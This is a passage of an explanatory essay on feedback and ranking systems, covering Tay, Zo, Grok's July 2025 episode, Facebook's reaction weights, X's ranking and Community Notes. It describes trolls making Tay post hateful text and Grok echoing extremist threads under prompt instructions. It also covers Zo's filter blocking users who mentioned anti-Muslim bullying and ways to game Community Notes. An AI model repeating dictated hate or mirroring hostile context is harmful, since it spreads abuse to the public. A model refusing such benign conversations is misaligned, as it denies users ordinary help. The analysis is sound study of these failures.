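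Asking Tay didn't help either. Ftrain's *Tay, This Week's It Bot* describes asking it which database it used. Tay answered that talking with humans was its only way to learn, but a chatbot can produce that answer without any information about how it works. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, insisted that it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Even if that's true, Tay could still have absorbed what users told it. XiaoIce also searched for its replies, and its developers kept adding users' conversations to the database it searched.

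Some chatbots do absorb what users say to them. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer checked the logs and traced the change to one especially hateful user. The bot improved over the following months as it picked up more words from other people, though it still relapsed occasionally. Nobody outside Microsoft could trace Tay's behavior this way, because the company never released Tay's logs.

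Even a complete archive of the tweets wouldn't show whether Tay learned from its users. If the replies that users hadn't dictated became nastier during the day, that could mean Tay was learning, but the questions were probably getting nastier too. A good test would have been to ask Tay the same harmless questions every hour from new accounts. There is no sign that anyone did this during the 16 hours Tay was online, and it can't be done now. Dictation is the best explanation for most of the worst tweets, but whether Tay also learned anything from users remains unknown.

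### Why a small group was enough

With Cobot or GroupLens, other people's feedback could outweigh one person's. Tay's "repeat after me" function didn't aggregate feedback, so one troll could use it to produce an offensive tweet even if 10,000 other people had pleasant conversations with Tay.

If 300 people each dictated three tweets, those 900 tweets would be less than 1% of Tay's output and would barely affect an average over all its conversations. But each would be a public statement from an account with Microsoft's name attached, and a screenshot would survive even if Microsoft deleted the original. Readers judged Tay by its worst tweets, which was reasonable because those tweets called for genocide.

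The trolls also saw results immediately, while someone who plants false ratings in a recommender may never find out whether they worked. A person who typed a slogan to Tay could see it on Twitter moments later and share it on 4chan, and others could then copy the method and try to outdo the result. The audience rewarded the most shocking tweets, so people had a reason to keep going even if Tay learned nothing.

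None of the published reports mentions a cap on how much one account could get Tay to post on the first day. The "too fast" message from 30 March suggests that Tay had a rate limit by then. Such a limit slows down one persistent user but does little against hundreds of people who each send a few messages. Blocking the command, or filtering everything Tay posted however it was produced, would have helped much more. Microsoft could have stopped the dictation this way without having to tell trolls from helpful users, a problem BlenderBot 3's developers later worked on.

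### Who was to blame?

"Coordinated attack" fairly describes part of what happened, since people shared instructions and encouraged each other. It fits the first six hours less well if Thomas is right that the trolling was mostly random. It also leaves out Microsoft's role, since many critics thought the company should have expected an attack.

Fortune pointed to a precedent from the previous year, a Coca-Cola bot that turned hostile tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. The bot ran until the website Gawker got it to do this with lines from *Mein Kampf*. That prank used almost the same trick as the one on Tay, also involved Hitler, and had been widely reported 13 months earlier.

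Zoë Quinn, a game designer whom Tay had insulted, argued that developers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Neff and Nagy also quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who said a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) objects to blaming trolls rather than designers. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), the AI researcher Bryson thought that Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already higher, but gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

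To study how the public assigned blame, Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the worst of humanity, and others saw it as a threat and compared it to machines from science fiction. The researchers found neither view satisfying, because the first leaves out the technology and the second leaves out the people. They argue that Tay's behaviour came from users and software together, and point out that similar software had behaved far better on Chinese social networks.

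The comparison with XiaoIce may have misled Microsoft. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) notes that XiaoIce operated where speech was more restricted, while Twitter had a known problem with harassment. XiaoIce's good record was therefore weak evidence about what Americans would do to Tay in public.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the most detailed case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They argue that software which changes itself in response to the public always has this kind of vulnerability, so its developers should expect behaviour they can't predict. They want developers to start such software in a controlled setting with volunteers, have a review board check it, be open about what they don't know, and test it more than ordinary software. They also think that people should have monitored Tay's output, which would have kept the offensive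 tweets from the public and denied the attackers an audience.

Monitoring every tweet would have been practical. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per check, it would have taken about nine people working at once, and more for busy periods and difficult cases. That would have slowed the conversation down, but Microsoft could easily have afforded it for one day, or let in fewer users. It's unclear how closely anyone was watching. Microsoft's profile of Lili Cheng, who directed one of the groups behind Tay, describes her waking up to discover that Tay had gone rogue, but someone else may have been on duty.

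Much of this criticism assumes that Tay learned to be abusive. If it was mostly repeating dictated text, Microsoft looks more careless, because it could have predicted the problem without any theory of machine learning and found it through ordinary testing. But Tay would then be a weaker example of the special danger Miller and colleagues describe. Their advice about learning software may still be right, and the developer whose bot turned racist would probably agree with it.

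### Zo, the cautious successor

Microsoft's developers concluded that they should release chatbots more gradually. In VentureBeat's *How Microsoft plans to find you the best bots*, they recommended starting on an experimental scale, making mistakes there and building a following over time. Zo, which replaced Tay in December 2016, began on Kik and had much stricter filters.

Even so, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare in 2017, it replied that the Quran was "very violent". Zo drew its replies mainly from a fixed index of forum conversations, so it could give an offensive reply to an innocent question without learning from trolls. Tay, too, could easily have given its answer about Gervais without learning it from trolls.

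The filters also blocked people who weren't trolling. In 2018, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz that Zo was sympathetic when a user mentioned being bullied, but shut the conversation down if the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. The filter reacted to the word "Muslim" regardless of what the user meant. Zo's filters thus sometimes kept minorities from talking about the kind of abuse that Tay, which lacked such protection, had exposed them to. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

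### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people compared it to Tay, but by xAI's account, the cause was neither users dictating its words nor Grok learning from them.

xAI explained that a change to the code around the language model had been active for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay was online. The change added old instructions to the text that the model read before each reply. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI found the lines responsible by testing different versions of the instructions. When a thread contained extremist posts, Grok followed their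 lead instead of declining or disagreeing.

Users influenced Grok only because their posts were in the model's input when it replied. The model hadn't changed, and xAI responded by removing the instructions rather than retraining it.

Trolls can do more with this mechanism than with "repeat after me" because they don't have to supply the exact words. A few hateful posts can set the tone, and the model writes the rest. The result also looks more like the chatbot's own opinion, even when readers can see the whole thread. But xAI could rerun the same posts with and without each instruction and see what changed. Microsoft could presumably have done something similar with Tay and its "repeat after me" command in 2016, but it never published a result.

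## Facebook's News Feed: deciding how much each reaction counts

Facebook's News Feed is a list of posts that the company arranges for each user. Like GroupLens, it uses the behaviour of similar people to predict what someone will respond to. But GroupLens relied mainly on one kind of rating, while Facebook users can like a post, comment on it, share it or react with an angry face. Facebook's engineers therefore had to decide how many likes each of the other responses was worth. They lowered the value of an angry face from five likes in 2017 to zero in 2020.

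Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Journalists described many of the studies in them only briefly, often without sample sizes or margins of error.

### One score from many predictions

According to an engineering post by Facebook (2021), the feed had more than 1,000 posts a day to choose from for the average user. A quick model narrowed these down to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimated how likely the user was to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The feed combined these estimates into one score:

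score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The sum has one term for each kind of reaction. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 30. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of commenting on it, the post scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The comment adds three times as much to the score as the like, although its probability is only a tenth as high. The posts with the highest scores go near the top of the feed, after some adjustments for variety.

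Other people's reactions to a post have no fixed value in this formula. Ten thousand angry reactions move the post up someone's feed only if they raise the model's estimate of how likely that person is to react too.

Facebook makes its predictions for each user, but the weights are largely company policy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), reconstructs the 2018 formula with one list of weights, set by hand, and an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting. Facebook's published formula allows the weights to vary between users, and the company wrote in 2021 that it was still researching further personalisation. The lists that journalists found in the leaked documents don't vary between users.

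### From five points to zero

Facebook added the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions in 2016. From 2017, each counted as much as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than clicking "like", so the engineers treated it as a sign of a stronger response. The company was also trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and commented. Publicly, it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

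In January 2018 Facebook reorganised the feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour friends and family, and posts that started conversations. Staff had worked out the weights in little more than a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021). They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post.

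The weights therefore partly measured what kept people posting, which may differ from what their friends wanted to read. They also didn't always match the survey answers. Many people cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a substantial message earned as many points as a substantial comment.

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Metz and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) give the same figures but differ on the points for replying to an event invitation. Facebook could halve the total if the people involved were only members of the same group, and multiply it by 0.3 if they were strangers.

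To see what the later changes did, suppose Facebook is choosing which of two posts to put at the top of Maya's feed. One is a friend's photo of a dog, which Maya has a 30% chance of liking and a 2% chance of marking with "love". The other attacks a local politician, and Maya has a 5% chance of liking it and a 10% chance of reacting with an angry face.

| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Dog photo | Political attack |
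|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | **0.55** |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | **0.45** |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.33** | 0.20 |
| From autumn 2020 | 2 | 0 | **0.34** | 0.05 |

If all emoji count the same, the attack ranks first whenever an emoji is worth more than about 3.1 likes. Merrill and Oremus date the final cut to September 2020, but according to an internal post quoted by Metz, it was planned for around 1 October.

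The example leaves out comments, which could reverse the result. Suppose Maya has a 1% chance of commenting on the photo and a 4% chance of commenting on the attack. Until autumn 2020, even a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. At that weight the photo scores 0.49 and the attack 0.65, so the attack ranks higher even if the angry face counts for nothing. Narayanan raises the same concern about the real changes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high, which may have favoured posts that start arguments. The available documents don't show whether this happened.

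### What an angry face means

Cobot's users could type "punish" when they wanted less of something. An angry face on Facebook is harder to interpret. Three people might react with one to a news story about a mayor accused of corruption. The first thinks the story is a smear and wants fewer like it. The second is angry at the mayor and wants more reporting like it. The third supports a rival party and is enjoying the attack. Under the 2017 weights, Facebook counted all three reactions as reasons to show similar posts.

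Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry face, although at the time this would have led the News Feed to show the user more posts of the kind they disliked. Some employees defended anger, pointing out that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Other emoji are ambiguous too. A 2019 internal note warned that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult when it appeared on a serious post.

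No single weight suits all three readers of the story about the mayor. A positive weight gives the first reader more of what they object to. A negative weight would withhold reporting that the second reader wants. It might also help the mayor's supporters bury the story if one faction's reactions affected predictions for others. A weight of zero avoids these mistakes by ignoring everyone's anger. Facebook could also ask people what they meant. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021), the company said it would look at posts with many angry reactions and ask users what they wanted to see less of.

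### What Facebook's researchers found

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. They also found that political figures were "weaponizing" the reaction. By July, a proposal to reduce the value of several emoji was circulating, but the company dropped a plan to apply the reduction worldwide. One employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because the change would have meant treating some emotions differently from others.

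The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" promoted far more posts. The totals for a typical week support this, with 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points per emoji, the angry faces would have supplied less than 2% of the points from all three. But the feed compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of post. In Maya's feed, they supplied 0.50 of the political attack's 0.55 points. The totals are good evidence that the angry face didn't dominate Facebook as a whole, but they show little about its effect on political posts.

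When Facebook finally cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists, and their activity on the site didn't fall. This undercuts the worry that a calmer feed would reduce engagement, at least for this change. The reports don't give the size of the improvements. The choice of number wasn't purely scientific, since staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

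Reshares seem to have been a larger problem. Internal memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz describe misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Part of the algorithm promoted posts predicted to draw comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this effect for political and health posts, after tests showed that doing so limited false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure whose side effects the staff were trying to fix.

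Even when Facebook recognised a post as harmful, its ranking system could fail to hold the post back. One way Facebook demoted such posts was to halve their scores. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still easily reach the top of the feed.

### Politicians and publishers respond to the weights

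Feedback from Cobot's users could change only Cobot's behavior, while Facebook's weights also changed what people wrote, because anyone who wanted a large audience had a reason to write posts that would score well.

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported complaints from European political parties about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

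These accounts come from the parties themselves, and it is easier to blame an algorithm than to take responsibility for a negative campaign. The Polish figure is one team's estimate. A separate analysis found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. Still, the parties' complaints fit what Facebook was seeing among publishers. In November 2018 an internal study found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites.

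BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained to Facebook that autumn that divisive posts were spreading best. One called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

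Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 measure wasn't a "sea change", because the feed already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

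Stone makes a fair point but answers a stronger claim than the one in the documents. They suggest that the weights rewarded hostility, whether or not it was already increasing. The 2018 change also had benefits. It slowed the decline in comments, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

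### Did Twitter's users want what they reacted to?

Facebook's documents don't show whether people wanted the posts that the ranking favoured. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X), which also ranked posts by predicted reactions.

Researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, describing how each tweet made them feel, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets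 under any system.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the recent tweets' ratings varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

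If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.75 standard deviations would make the average political tweet chosen by the algorithm angrier than about 77% of the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After seeing these tweets, readers felt worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08).

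Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but liked its political choices less than the recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Facebook usage also dropped at once when the company turned ranking off, according to an employee presentation described in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin). So a political tweet can hold the attention of someone who would rather not have seen it.

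Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more content from their own side.

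The study captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. The changes in readers' feelings may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on how people felt about the other party. But those experiments changed only some users' feeds, and politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else, so the experiments couldn't measure what would happen if a Polish party no longer had a reason to post attacks.

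### Surveys and controls

Since 2019 Facebook has asked some users whether a post was "worth your time" and used the answers in its ranking. Gupta also describes asking users which topics they wanted more or less of, and making the button for hiding a post more prominent. This explicit feedback is less ambiguous than an angry reaction but much scarcer, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers from those of the few people who respond.

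Survey answers can also conflict with the company's interests. In early 2021 Facebook trained models on surveys about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version.

In August 2021, Facebook also said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists further steps, including showing civic content less often and no longer recommending political groups. These changes reduce the rewards for political outrage, but they also shrink the audience for careful political reporting.

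### Large feeds in 2026

The weighted sum is still in use, and X is the best-documented example because it publishes its weights. Twitter had already released a version in March 2023, the month after the audit. According to one reading of that version, quoted in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets.

On 13 August 2026, X added its working weights to its public code, as Antipov reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The code predicts about sixty kinds of behaviour for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for reporting the post.

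X's weights, like Facebook's, multiply predicted probabilities, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 30% chance of liking a post and a 1-in-2,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.15 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.12. Reports need a large weight because they are rare. Because the weights apply to predictions, trolls can't each subtract 234 points from a post by reporting it, though their reports could still affect the model's later training or X's moderation.

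X has kept adjusting its weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who follows the code, the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions. X (2026) says it adapted the design from Grok-1, an early version of its chatbot's language model. The transformer uses each user's past behaviour to predict what they will do, rather than judging whether a post is good. An expert argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) that such a model can learn to promote anger without being instructed to, because angry posts get reactions. The results of the 2023 audit make this plausible, but that audit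 tested an older algorithm.

X also uses Grok to label posts that seem to be fishing for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies, which would remove the advantage that comments gave to the attack in Maya's feed. Mick couldn't confirm that this was already in effect, because the final switch isn't in the public code. X can also place a survey in the twelfth position of the feed.

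Outsiders can check how much a reply counts on X, but they know much less about Facebook's current weights. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes several models working together, with inputs that change frequently, so outsiders can't check whether Facebook still gives comments the high weight they had in 2020.

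## Community Notes: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes are short corrections that X displays under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X's main feed, by contrast, favours posts that will draw reactions, including hostile ones. Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. AI writers joined in September 2025, and by June 2026 X's own AI writer, trained partly on volunteers' ratings, was producing just over half of the notes on display.

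### Why a vote isn't enough

Suppose a post presents a photo from 2011 as yesterday's flood. A contributor can explain the error in a note and link to the original. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm then labels it "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". X shows notes labelled "helpful" to everyone and the rest only to contributors.

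Birdwatch's first algorithm required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). One faction can reach that figure by itself. Contributors mostly rate notes on posts they see while using the app, so a politician's followers may far outnumber opponents among the raters. If 90 of 100 raters belong to one side, they can pass a note that the other ten consider propaganda and reject any note that embarrasses their own side.

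### A formula that sets viewpoint aside

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the vote with matrix factorisation, a method common in recommenders. It predicts the rating that user *u* would give to note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful;
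- iᵤ, how lenient this rater is;
- fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a positive or negative number;
- iₙ, how helpful the note is beyond what the other terms explain.

The product fᵤ × fₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, without any data on users' politics, so people who like and dislike the same notes get similar numbers.

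The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so as to minimise the following total, summing each part over the relevant ratings, raters or notes:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ iᵤ² + Σ iₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σ fᵤ² + Σ fₙ²)

The first part penalises bad predictions. The rest is regularisation, which penalises large values so that a handful of ratings doesn't produce extreme estimates. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when both could explain why people liked a note, the algorithm attributes the ratings mostly to viewpoint.

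Community Notes has to show everyone the same notes, so it uses only iₙ, whereas a film site would use the whole formula to predict what each person would enjoy. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its iₙ was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

### Two notes with 85% approval

Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Seventeen have a viewpoint of +1, three have a viewpoint of −1, and all are equally lenient. Let μ be 0.17. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports this value from running the algorithm on X's full data.

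| | "Helpful" from the 17 | "Helpful" from the 3 | Total | Viewpoint fₙ | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 17 | 0 | 85% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Note B | 14 | 3 | 85% | −0.08 | 0.73 |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule, but X displays only note B under the new one. The formula fits note A's ratings almost perfectly if the note is moderately helpful and strongly slanted. It then predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1 from the seventeen raters and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.50 = 0 from the other three.

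Suppose the seventeen all approve of a third note and the other three haven't rated it. These ratings fit a helpful note and a slanted one equally well, so the penalties determine iₙ, which is only 0.14. If the two penalties were equal, iₙ would be 0.41, just enough for X to display a note that only one side had rated.

### Who gets to rate and write

For the pilot, Twitter accepted only people in the US who had a verified phone number, two-factor authentication and no rule violations in the past year. New contributors now start by rating other people's notes and have to build up a record before they can write their own.

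The 2022 algorithm also filtered the ratings by running twice. After the first run, it compared each person's early ratings with the provisional verdicts and dropped anyone whose ratings matched less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people whose own notes had done badly, then recalculated everything without them. Only ratings made before a note had a verdict counted towards a person's match rate, so people couldn't raise it by copying published results. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

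That is far more than 5%, the level at which the filters Fleisig and colleagues tested began to distort opinion. Community Notes has a better standard of comparison, since a provisional verdict needs support from both sides and a minority view alone doesn't disqualify anyone. But a person who sincerely rejects notes that both sides accept still loses their vote. One alternative is to give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable from their viewpoint, which wouldn't penalise consistent dissent.

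The public code has since gained more checks. Truong and colleagues describe a limit on slant that requires fₙ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, however high iₙ is. In practice, notes also need about ten ratings before X will display them, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers. Other components look for abuse and for brigades (groups of contributors who rate together).

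### Do the notes change minds?

Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users who weren't contributors a misleading tweet, either alone or with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Republicans, the smaller party among the respondents, also found the notes chosen by matrix factorisation more helpful than those chosen by the old rule, by about ten percentage points, compared with three for Democrats.

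However, the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's score may have been partly due to luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. That survey didn't retest the old rule, so the survey evidence that bridging beats a supermajority comes from the same data that led Twitter to choose it. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

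Twitter then ran an A/B test during normal use. People who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies of sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The notes also seem accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines, where Allen and colleagues found that 97% of a sample were entirely accurate.

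These benefits begin only when a note becomes visible. Truong and colleagues report that 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 did so, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who will see a post have already seen it. A public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) links this criticism to a new scoring method that X began piloting in November 2025.

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes were still waiting for more ratings in October 2026, a share that had barely changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of such notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few for a verdict. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

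### A veto for each side

In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late count of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral election had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post got 4.6 million views. The claim was false. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, as DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, but none of the notes reached consensus.

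The algorithm was working as designed. Note A in the example could be propaganda that one side likes or an accurate correction that the other side refuses to accept, and it would get the same ratings and the same score either way. Wojcik and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a bridging rule might fail on the most divisive subjects and instead choose good notes about trivial ones, although they hadn't seen this happen.

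Four months after the Los Angeles vote, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined false claims about the US midterm elections. X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some of the false posts came from Elon Musk, X's owner. The figure doesn't show how often a claim went unflagged because a faction blocked a note, because too few people rated one, or because nobody wrote one.

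Showing fewer notes to gain more trust may still be worthwhile, because a note that one party regards as enemy propaganda may persuade few of its members. But the people who most need a correction about an election are often on the side that rejects it, and a faction that rejects every inconvenient note can keep those notes off its own posts.

### Simulated saboteurs

Truong and colleagues measured how many dishonest raters the algorithm could withstand. Researchers can't tell from real data which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest, so the team simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with the number of ratings per note and per rater matched to X's data. They then ran X's public code on the simulated ratings.

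The algorithm made many mistakes even with honest raters. In an ideal test, where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3% of the notes it should have displayed. With ratings as sparse as X's, it withheld at least 30% to 40%, and over 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Many of the wrongly published notes must have nearly qualified, though, because without saboteurs the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those a perfect algorithm would have chosen.

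The researchers then added raters who voted against every helpful note. At first the reputation filter removed most of them. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the consensus that the filter relied on, so it stopped removing them. From that point the algorithm published no helpful notes.

Saboteurs who attacked only one side's notes had to make up a larger share of raters, about 20%. At that share, they suppressed every helpful note from that side without affecting the other side's notes. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, saboteurs making up as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

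These percentages are alarming but hard to apply to X. More than 1.1 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be over 55,000 people, though fewer would be needed if many of the other raters are inactive. The simulated saboteurs were also spread across all notes, while a real group would concentrate on the few it cared about. Since a note may have only ten or twenty ratings, that group could be much smaller.

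### Five accounts and 84 tweets

Something like this may have happened during the UK's 2024 election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that voted against 97% of the corrective notes on tweets they were protecting. They also submitted notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording. On 84 tweets by then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts, an unusually high share of the visible notes disappeared.

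It is unclear who ran the accounts. They may not have caused the notes to disappear, since honest Conservatives would also have been rating notes on those tweets. Some of the group's objections were reasonable. X didn't answer Indicator's questions.

The closest work to a reply is *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studied the reverse attack, in which a group gets a bad note published by faking agreement between opponents. Using X's historical data, the researchers found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. A real attacker would probably have achieved less, because they tested only the core formula without the other safeguards. The researchers have since added defences to X's algorithm.

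They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. With seventeen approvals from one side, the third note in the earlier example had an iₙ of 0.14 and an fₙ of 0.69, so the predicted rating from an opponent was 0.17 + 0.14 − 0.69 = −0.38. An opponent who rates it "not helpful" gives it a 0, which is higher than predicted. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of the note's slant, and iₙ rises to 0.32. A group that understood this could have members pose as opponents and rate notes "not helpful" where that would raise the notes' scores.

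### AI writers and their quotas

Since September 2025, anyone with a suitable X account has been able to connect an AI program that proposes notes, but only people can rate them. Like human contributors, the programs must qualify to write notes. X checks each program's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that contributors approved in the past. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

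After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

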